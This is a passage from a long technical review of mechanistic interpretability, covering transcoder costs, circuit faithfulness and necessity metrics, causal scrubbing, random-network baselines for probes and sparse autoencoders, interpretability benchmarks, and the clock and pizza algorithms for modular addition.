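If two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but it also removes real ones in which one feature always switches another off. The approach worked best for addition, where the researchers could check features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. In that case, the connections showed how features for particular digits lead to features for the sum. Outside such narrow domains, the researchers mostly found the connections hard to understand.

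Several papers from 2026 have broadened what researchers can explain with a graph. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines the results into graphs for whole sentences. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces what leads to a concept that a probe detects, so the target need not be an output token. Both still start from particular inputs, so a researcher would have to compare results across many inputs to make a claim about a task.

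Arora and colleagues look for a circuit for the whole task from the start. They average each neuron's importance over 300 pairs of sentences and test the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than a single graph, although the new sentences follow the same templates.

### The cost in computing and labour

Training the transcoder is the largest computing cost. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, in hours on an H100, an Nvidia chip for data centres:

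| Model | Transcoder features | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3,844 |

The larger figure amounts to 20 days on eight chips. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute because every feature needs a separate output vector for each layer it writes to. But they need fewer features than ordinary transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues found that they did at least as well with the same training compute.

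Researchers have to train transcoders only once per model, and they can share the result. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two fellows at Anthropic, built Circuit Tracer, an open-source tool that works with existing transcoders. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the tool calculates and displays attribution graphs and lets users change features to see how the output responds. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for people who need to train their own cross-layer transcoders.

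Once a transcoder exists, calculating a graph is quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that it took seconds for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. The researchers traced only the 7,500 most influential features to save memory, and this limit partly explains the speed.

Reading the graph takes much longer than computing it. Lindsey and colleagues said an experienced person usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, and testing it can take more time. This is far quicker than doing a study like the one on Chinchilla from scratch, but at that rate 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph.

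Finding candidate circuits is easier to automate. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier system that discovered thousands of SAE-feature circuits without anyone specifying the behaviours in advance. Such a system saves researchers from having to choose behaviours and search for the relevant parts of the model, but it leaves them with thousands of proposed explanations to check.

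## Testing whether a claimed explanation is true of the model

A circuit diagram can look convincing even when it is wrong, and automated methods now produce far more diagrams than anyone can check by eye. To judge an explanation, a researcher has to intervene on the model, score the result, and compare that score with what a wrong explanation would score. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers skip this comparison.

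### Faithful, complete and minimal circuits

Wang and colleagues judged the IOI circuit by three criteria, which later studies have adapted:

- A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the full model when everything outside it is ablated.
- It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing it doesn't need.

Faithfulness isn't enough because a model can have redundant parts. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer, and the circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is faithful, because that head is sufficient. But if that head is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still works using the other head. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit and the model to perform similarly when any subset of the circuit is removed from both. Their circuit's 26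 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to check them all, so they tested some and searched for ones whose removal made the circuit and the model perform differently.

Redundancy also makes minimality harder to test. If the circuit contains two redundant heads, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary. The test therefore counts a head as necessary if removing it has an effect after some other heads have been removed.

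Later papers use these words differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures faithfulness by KL divergence and minimality simply by the share of the model's edges that are in the circuit. It treats completeness as necessity, meaning that accuracy should fall to nearly zero when the circuit is removed. Each of its 75 circuits also beat all 100 random sets of edges of the same size. This test is a sensible minimum, but a mediocre circuit could also pass it, because most random edges have nothing to do with the task.

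### Five dimensions for any method

Criteria for circuits don't easily fit a probe or an SAE. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions that apply more widely:

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the real effects of interventions? | Correlation between each component's score and the effect of ablating it |
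| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which ablating them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Overlap between results from different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to this behaviour? | Removing them, isolating them, and testing other behaviours |
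| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Gain in accuracy when people predict the model's output |

Attribution faithfulness is narrower than circuit faithfulness. It refers to the accuracy of the estimates that a method such as edge attribution patching uses to rank components, which can be wrong even if the final circuit works.

One of their stability scores measures whether an intervention has the same effect when the researcher rewords a prompt:

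consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) / (average squared effect)

If ablating a circuit lowers the score by 2 on one wording and by 4 on another, the variance is 1 and the average square is 10, so the consistency is 0.9. If the two effects are instead 3 and −3, the consistency is 0.

A method can do well on one dimension and badly on another. SAE features, for example, often have clear labels, but many change with the random seed. Human interpretability takes the most resources to test. If an explanation raises people's accuracy at predicting a model's answers from 60% to 75%, the 15-point gain may depend on how much the participants already know about interpretability. Barez and colleagues accept that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources. The framework is most useful for noticing what a paper hasn't tested.

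### Working out the scores

Suppose a behaviour scores 3.5 in the full model, 0.7 with the circuit removed and 2.8 with only the circuit left. Then

necessity = 1 − 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.8

sufficiency = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

The sufficiency and necessity scores can differ. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.

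Specificity measures whether the circuit matters mainly for this behaviour. A drop in the target score isn't enough to show this, because removing a model's entire first layer would damage almost every behaviour. In this example, removing the circuit lowers the target score by 2.8. If it also lowers the score on a control behaviour by 1.4, the specificity is 2.8 / (2.8 + 1.4), or about 0.67. The result depends heavily on the choice of controls, and with no controls it is always 1.

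Some researchers also subtract a baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as

(circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

where "empty" is the score with every component ablated. If ablation uses averages that leave a score of 0, the circuit above has a faithfulness of 0.8. If it uses activations from sentences with the names swapped, the empty circuit might score −3.5, and the same 2.8 would give (2.8 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.9. A reader can't compare the two percentages without knowing the baseline.

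Specificity always lies between 0 and 1, but the other ratios can fall outside that range. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that faithfulness is above 1 when the circuit scores higher than the full model, and negative when it scores lower than the fully ablated one. Necessity can also exceed 1. For the IOI circuit it is about 1.3, which is the drop of 4.75 that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured divided by the original study's starting score of 3.56. A necessity above 1 means that the rest of the model now ranks the wrong name above the right one, so it isn't better than a necessity of 1.

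Ratios also behave badly when the denominator is small. Consider two prompts on which the circuit falls short of the model by the same amount:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.1 | −0.2 | −2.00 |

The average ratio is −0.54, which makes the circuit look very poor, but dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 0.85. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes the very bad scores on such prompts to the metric rather than to major defects in the circuit, and favours dividing the totals. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the usual ratio is unreliable on broad datasets such as MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and proposes a different score. Barez and colleagues recommend scores with fixed bounds, which are easier to average. Papers should still report the raw values,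 because they show when a circuit outperforms its model, which probably means the circuit has left something out.

### Why 0.9 can be a poor score

Researchers often score an SAE by how much of the model's performance its reconstructions preserve. Suppose the loss, which is lower for better predictions, is 3.0 originally, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 5.0 with the activations ablated. Then

loss recovery = (3.2 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) = 0.9

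This score means that the SAE avoids 90% of the loss increase caused by the ablation, not that it preserves 90% of what the model can do. The score therefore depends on how badly the ablation damages the model. If a gentler ablation gave a loss of 4.0, the score would be 0.8, and if a harsher one gave 13.0, it would be 0.98, even though the reconstruction and the harm it does would be the same.

The average can also hide large increases in loss on a small share of tokens. If the reconstruction left the loss unchanged on 95% of tokens and raised it by 4 on the other 5%, the average loss would rise by 0.2. The probability of the right answer would fall by a factor of about 55 on the affected tokens, which might be the ones that require a rare skill.

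Small improvements in loss also take a lot of compute, so a small increase can cancel the gains from a lot of training, as happened when Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE into GPT-4. For these reasons, a paper should report the raw losses and, ideally, results on tasks that people care about.

Barez and colleagues state that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, but they cite no study for this range and don't specify how to measure it. Most circuit studies report the share of a score that the circuit recovers, which isn't variance and depends on the ablation, the baseline and the size of the circuit. The range is plausible as an informal impression, but it shouldn't be used as a standard for judging a new circuit.

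### When the worse circuit scores higher

Researchers use faithfulness both to report on circuits and to choose between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing by faithfulness leads to the better circuit. They swapped some parts of known circuits for others, keeping the size the same. They then scored each version's faithfulness by KL divergence on one set of prompts and measured its behaviour on another, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the intact model.

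When both measurements replaced activations with those from other prompts, the worse-behaved of two edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, across four tasks in ordinary language models. For circuits found by automated search methods, the rate was 13.2% to 24.4%. When the faithfulness test replaced activations with zeros instead, it ranked 53.4% of pairs the wrong way round on a task about choosing a later year. The researchers judged behaviour on this task by whether the chosen year was later, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher chose a later year about 26 percentage points less often.

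Geng and colleagues attribute wrong rankings to the replacement itself. Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the circuit's own parts, so a circuit can score well because it still works on unusual inputs. Restoring some of the missing signals reversed 96 of 100 wrong rankings. But they had selected those 100 cases, so the result supports the explanation without showing how often it applies.

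Some disagreement between the two measures is also unavoidable. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%, a tiny change can flip its answer while barely affecting the KL divergence. The measure of behaviour also relies on ablating everything outside the circuit, so a circuit that scores worse has only been shown to be worse under one kind of replacement. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose between two circuits based on a small difference in faithfulness, especially after zero ablation.

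### Testing what the parts are supposed to do

The parts of a faithful circuit are sufficient for the behaviour, but the researcher's account of what they do could still be wrong. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test that account directly.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers as children learn to at school. It adds the units, sets a "carry" to 1 if they come to 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens. The researcher also claims that certain features in the residual stream hold the carry and nothing else. Mueller and colleagues use this example to explain an interchange intervention:

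1. Run the model on 30 + 47, where the carry is 0, and save the features.
2. Run it on 17 + 25, where the carry is normally 1, but insert the saved features.
3. Work out what the hypothesis predicts. The units still end in 2, but the tens are now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer should be 32.
4. Compare this prediction with the model's answer.

The test is informative because other explanations predict different answers:

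| Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 32 | The features hold the carry |
| 42 | The features have no effect here, or the model has another copy of the carry |
| 77 | The features hold the whole answer to 30 + 47 |

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of sums and reports the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer. The researcher has to choose the pairs carefully, because if both sums have a carry of 1, the hypothesis predicts no change, and even features that have no effect on the answer would pass.

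Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes replacements that *shouldn't* change the answer:

1. Use the hypothesis to decide which inputs are equivalent for a given part of the model. For the carry features, all sums with a carry of 1 are equivalent.
2. Run the model on 17 + 25, but take the carry features from another such sum, for instance 38 + 46.
3. Replace the parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with their values from arbitrary sums.
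4. Repeat this for many sums and measure how much performance falls.

If the features swapped in from 38 + 46 hold only the carry, the model should still answer 42. If they also hold the last digit of the answer, the model might say 44, because 84 ends in 4. An interchange intervention between two sums whose answers have the same last digit would not reveal this extra information. But a hypothesis that claims very little can easily pass causal scrubbing. If a researcher claims only that the features depend on the whole input, no two different sums are equivalent, so there is nothing to swap.

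When researchers have tested the carry hypothesis on real models, the results have been mediocre. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, using the best method at the best layer. Swapping the whole vector, without looking for carry features, got 45%. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 44% and 35%. Either the methods haven't found the right features or these models don't carry the 1. The second possibility is serious because Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to add numbers by parallel paths instead. Results were much better for the hypothesis that a model answers multiple-choice questions by first finding the position of the right answer and then retrieving its letter. Features for the position reached over 90% at the best layers.

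Researchers need a control even when accuracy is high. The most successful methods train a transformation of the activations until interventions have the predicted effect. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible, non-linear transformation may be able to find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't have. The same problem arises when a powerful probe computes the answer itself.

### Running the same analysis on a random network

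One way to measure how many false findings a method produces is to apply it to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

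For their own experiments, Méloux and colleagues trained probes on a language model and on 100 copies of it with random weights. They then calculated

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (number of copies + 1)

If four of the 100 copies match the trained model, p is 5/101, or just under 0.05. With only 20 copies, p can still be below 0.05, but only if none of them matches the trained model.

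They first probed BERT, a language model from 2018, for whether film reviews were positive or negative. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. When they probed for parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the random copies. In a third experiment, they probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places, this time randomising only the layers after the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone predicted location fairly well (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers slightly improved it, and the difference was clear by the last few layers.

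The trained layers may still contain the information. A word like "awful" is evidence of a bad review before any layer processes it, and random layers scramble its vector without destroying that evidence. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore credits the model with information that was already in the words. The comparison with random copies measures how much the trained layers add. These experiments cover only probing, on small and fairly old models, so they don't show how often published findings about large models would fail.

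Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would then state exactly what they are trying to explain, report their uncertainty, and test the finding against a suitable random or partly trained network. Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements so far, such as control tasks for probes, have been statistical remedies, in answer to the possible objection that better methods will solve these problems without more statistics. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. This exemption seems right, and it would apply to many of the attribution graphs, as long as nobody later cites them as established mechanisms.

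Adding random copies doesn't solve the problem that a trained model may contain several circuits that all pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature had fired on the marked tokens in a passage.

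In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. The descriptions therefore depend on regularities in the text, but those regularities needn't come from anything the model has learned.

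The features themselves did differ: those in the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, while those in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that fires only on the word "bank" is very easy to describe, so an SAE can score highly for interpretability just by finding features that detect particular tokens. Heap and colleagues recommend random models as a routine baseline, along with measures of how abstract the features are. Earlier studies of one-layer transformers and of models trained on chess had more favourable results, so random networks don't always do this well.

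Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random instead. These crippled SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
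| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The label "partly random" overstates the randomness of one version, which lets each feature's direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point and so leaves room for learning. But the result still casts doubt on treating these scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's real features.

Their experiment with artificial data is more direct because the true features are known. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, some common and some very rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on these vectors. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features they contain.

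### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can also test explanations of circuits on transformers whose circuits are already known. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, translates a short program into transformer weights, so an explanation of that transformer can be checked against the program. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. The transformers in InterpBench, from 2024, are closer to ordinary models because they are trained to implement a circuit the researchers chose.

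Mueller and colleagues include a model of this second kind in MIB, with a known circuit for IOI. They score a method by how reliably it ranks the circuit's real edges above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what chance should give. This allows a comparison with the same methods' results on the ordinary GPT-2 Small, where the score measures how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
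|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| The same, with integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Patching every edge separately was the best method on GPT-2 Small but worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have done poorly because they ran it on fewer examples. Still, the table gives little reason to think that a method that succeeds on a known circuit will also succeed on ordinary models, or the reverse. A known circuit is more useful for exposing bad methods than for confirming good ones, because failing to find a circuit that researchers deliberately put there counts against a method unless there is a good explanation.

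### Benchmarks on ordinary models

Without an answer key, benchmarks on ordinary models have to test what an explanation lets researchers do.

RAVEL (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about something without changing related facts. For example, a researcher copies selected features from "Tokyo" into "Paris" to make the model give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) averages two scores for this test, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the others. The average can mislead, because a method that changes nothing preserves all the other facts and so gets 0.5.

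RAVEL is one of eight measures in SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues used to compare over 200 SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs, the variant that reduces absorption, scored best on five of the eight but were slightly worse at reconstruction, so developers who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the evaluations now in SAEBench and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Both remove a few features and check whether this erases one concept without harming others. In some settings, SAEs scored worse on these measures the longer they trained, so an untrained SAE would score best. On one version, the average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores had to differ by 0.083 before the difference was reliable. These two measures were among the five that favoured Matryoshka SAEs, so the evidence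 for that advantage is weaker than it first appeared, though the other three measures still support it.

The most reliable measure Chanin found was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It could distinguish very different SAEs but was less able to distinguish variants of a single design, which are what developers usually need to compare.

MIB compares many kinds of methods on the same tasks, which are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. It uses four ordinary models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and keeps some test examples private. For circuits, it measures faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% of the edges upwards and combines the results into two scores. One averages the faithfulness, and the other averages its distance from 1, so lower is better. Faithfulness above 1 therefore raises the first score but makes the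 second worse. For example, if faithfulness is 0.5 for half of the range and 1.2 for the other half, the first score is 0.85 and the second is 0.35.

Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall in the original tests. In the 2025 shared task, three teams submitted eight newer methods, several of which improved on it in some cases. One team combined the rankings from several methods, and another discarded edges whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. The method that discarded unstable edges had an average distance of 0.01 for IOI in one model but 0.45 for multiple-choice questions in another, where plain edge attribution patching did better, at 0.09. The combined method's best result was an average faithfulness of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Its circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model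 does, although an explanation of the model should match the model's behaviour.

MIB also tests whether methods can find a particular variable, such as the carry in an addition or a city's country. Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn the relevant directions, did best in the original tests. In the shared task, adding a simple non-linear step improved on it for facts about cities. SAE features did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. These are different from the feed-forward neurons that Cammarata and others have labelled, so the result doesn't settle that dispute.

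Mueller and colleagues see the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress. That conclusion is fair for locating the relevant parts of a model on tasks like IOI, where the best methods leave almost no gap in faithfulness. But on the harder science questions, the smallest gap for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.18. None of the models tested has more than 8 billion parameters, and MIB tests whether a method locates a mechanism more than whether a researcher's explanation of it is correct. A good result on MIB is a reason to try a method on a larger model, but the explanation it produces there would still need to be tested separately.

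### A checklist for reading a paper

1. Does the paper claim that the model contains some information, that the information affects the output, or that a particular mechanism produces the output? The evidence should match the claim.
2. What did the researchers put in place of the activations they removed, and does the result hold with a different replacement?
3. Are there raw scores for the full model, the circuit alone, the model without the circuit, and the model with everything ablated?
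4. Did the explanation predict the result of a new intervention, and would another plausible explanation have predicted something else?
5. How well does the same analysis do on a random network, or with a random circuit of the same size?
6. How much do the results vary between prompts, wordings and random seeds?
7. How many cases did the researchers try, and what happened in the ones they don't show?

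## When other models or other explanations fit the same behaviour

A circuit that passes all of these tests might still be specific to the model where researchers found it, and another explanation of that model might have passed too. Comparing models can show that a circuit is specific to one of them, but rival explanations are easier to miss because researchers tend to stop looking once they find one that fits.

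### What separately trained models have in common

Among the universality studies in Rai and colleagues' roadmap, those that change only the random seed give the cleanest comparison, because any differences between the models must come from chance.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. Neuron 12 in one model has no reason to correspond to neuron 12 in another, so they recorded activations on 100 million tokens and correlated every pair of neurons across models. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently fired on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. These neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into a few families. Some had recognisable functions, such as switching off an attention head or making the model more or less certain about the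 next token.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five such models through training. Universal neurons appeared early and became more common, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% stayed universal at the next checkpoints. Ablating them significantly increased the models' loss, so the models rely on them.

The low percentage counts somewhat against Cammarata's view that neurons are good units of explanation, but doesn't refute it. Two models could have readable neurons and divide the same material among them differently, just as one neuron in Cammarata's squeezed layer covered curves that ten neurons had previously shared.

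Features that don't line up with single neurons may be more widely shared across models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that SAE features from different small transformers resembled each other more than they resembled their own models' neurons. But two SAEs trained on the same model can also differ in many of their features, so a missing match may be due to the SAEs rather than the models.

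Models also reuse parts across tasks. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Medium's circuits for the IOI task and the coloured-objects task share about 78% of their attention heads. This suggests that researchers may be able to explain a large model without starting again for every task, though both of these tasks involve picking one item from a short list in the prompt.

### Two ways to add hours on a dial

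Nobody knows all the algorithms that a language model might use to choose a name, but modular addition is simple enough for researchers to compare the possible algorithms exactly. In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained on this task placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this the clock algorithm and showed that similar networks often learn a different one, the pizza algorithm.

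On a 12-hour dial, each hour is worth 30 degrees. To work out 3 + 5, the clock algorithm adds 90 and 150 degrees to get 240, which is 8 o'clock. The network stores coordinates instead of angles, so it has to add them using trigonometric identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

The coordinates of 3 are (0, 1) and those of 5 are (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give (−0.5, −0.87), the point at 240 degrees.

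The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of (0, 1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is about (−0.43, 0.75), which lies inside the circle, 0.87 from the centre at 120 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 240 degrees, or 8 again. The doubling matters because averages for the same answer can point in opposite directions. 9 + 11 also makes 8, but its average points to 300 degrees. Doubling that gives 600, which is the same direction as 240. The points for each answer therefore form two opposite slices, which give the algorithm its name.

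Both algorithms give every possible answer c a score and choose the highest:

clock score = cos(30° · (a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(15° · (a − b))| · cos(30° · (a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is the average point's distance from the centre. It doesn't change which answer comes first unless it is zero, but it does change the score:

| Sum | Clock score for 8 | Pizza score for 8 |
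|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the dial, so their average is the centre, which has no direction to double. The averages for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 are also the centre, although the three sums have different answers. The clock algorithm can still compute these sums. Opposite inputs are therefore a good test for telling the two algorithms apart, while ordinary sums such as 3 + 5 only show that the network can add.

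Zhong and colleagues used numbers from 0 to 58, so no two were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs behave much like exactly opposite ones. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant. When they kept only one of the circles that the constant-attention network had learned, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. The constant-attention network could compensate by using all its circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

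They also tested how small changes to each input affected the scores. Moving either point has the same effect in the pizza algorithm, where only the average matters, but the effects usually differ in the clock algorithm because it multiplies the inputs together. On a measure where 100% means identical effects, the constant-attention network reached 99% and the standard one 33%. This makes sense because attention lets a network multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm needs little more than an absolute value, which ReLU neurons compute easily.

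Once the researchers had isolated a circle in the constant-attention network, the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in the network's scores, while the pizza formula explained over 99%. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza algorithm might have accepted the clock formula as a decent first approximation and attributed the rest to noise. The clock formula also doesn't fully fit the standard network, whose scores varied with the sum of the inputs, which the formula doesn't predict. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the final step is imperfect when only one circle is left.

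### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same algorithm. They compare the two to versions of a search program that store their data differently but visit the same items in the same order.

Their algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On the dial, the answer to 3 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It leaves no remainder when divided by 4, so it is 0, 4 or 8. Only 8 is in both sets, which mathematicians call cosets.

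Networks can't use exact cosets when the size of the dial is a prime number such as 59. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons then respond to approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. On a circle with the hours in their usual order, a neuron might respond to 7, 8 and 9. On a circle where each step is five hours, the neighbours of 8 are 3 and 1, so a neuron might respond to 3, 8 and 1. Again, only 8 is in both sets.

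This account predicts how many circles a network needs. According to the paper's theorem, 14 randomly chosen circles are enough for a dial of 59 numbers, and 20 for a dial of 590, if the right answer should have a 90% probability of beating every wrong one by at least half its own score. In the paper's experiments, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the dial's size, for both clock and pizza networks. The main exception was networks with one hidden layer and fixed input vectors, which learned every available circle.

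The shared description is more than a new label because it leads to this prediction. But it leaves out how each network combines its inputs, so it can't be used to predict which network will do poorly on 1 + 7. Whether the networks are evidence for universality depends on the level of detail, because they share a strategy, as the weak version requires, but carry it out differently.

### Explanations of networks that combine shuffles

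Adding hours is an example of what mathematicians call a group operation. Combining shuffles of a pack of cards is another, but here the order matters. Swapping the first two cards of ABC and then moving the first card to the end gives ACB. Doing the same in the opposite order gives CBA.

In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm for all such tasks. It represents every element of the group by a matrix, so that combining two elements becomes matrix multiplication. The score for a candidate answer c is

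score(c) = trace(ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c)⁻¹)

where ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. On the dial, the matrices are rotations. To score 8 as the answer to 3 + 5, one rotates by 90 degrees, then by 150, then back by 240. This ends up at the starting point and gives the maximum trace of 2. For 7, the result is 30 degrees off and the trace is 1.73. The proposal therefore includes the clock algorithm as a special case. Chughtai and colleagues called their evidence for universality mixed, because networks seemed to draw on one family of circuits, but which of them a particular network learned was arbitrary.

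The formula describes the scores but not how the neurons produce them. In 2024, Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles of five and six cards and found neurons organised around cosets. One coset, for example, contains all the shuffles that move the top card to the bottom. To check whether a combined shuffle belongs to it, a network only needs to track one card through both shuffles, without multiplying any matrices. Enough such checks identify the whole shuffle. In McCracken and colleagues' view, this refutes the claim that networks learn Chughtai's algorithm on every group and supports their own account, which extends the idea of cosets to include approximate ones.

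In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that neither explanation was complete enough to prove anything useful about a network's accuracy. They also found that changing one input shifts the network's scores roughly in line with the group operation. On the dial, changing 3 + 5 to 4 + 5 should move every score along by one hour. This regularity lets a proof cover many inputs at once. Shuffles of five cards give 14,400 pairs to check, and the proofs took about a third as long as checking every pair.

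The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks, though a guarantee is a much stricter test than a correlation. Researchers have spent years on networks with a single hidden layer and a task they fully understand, and still can't explain every one completely. Each new explanation also depended on somebody noticing a structure that the previous tests hadn't required.

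### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In the work on addition and shuffles, researchers found rival explanations one at a time. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a network small enough for an exhaustive search for explanations. It asks whether an explanation is identifiable, a concept from statistics that here means only one explanation meets the standard.

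Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions:

- Starting with circuits, they found 85 that gave the right answers on their own. Each had an average of about 536 interpretations in which the neurons consistently carried out logical steps, which makes 45,543 in all.
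- Starting with algorithms, they tested two and looked for neurons whose states matched the intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

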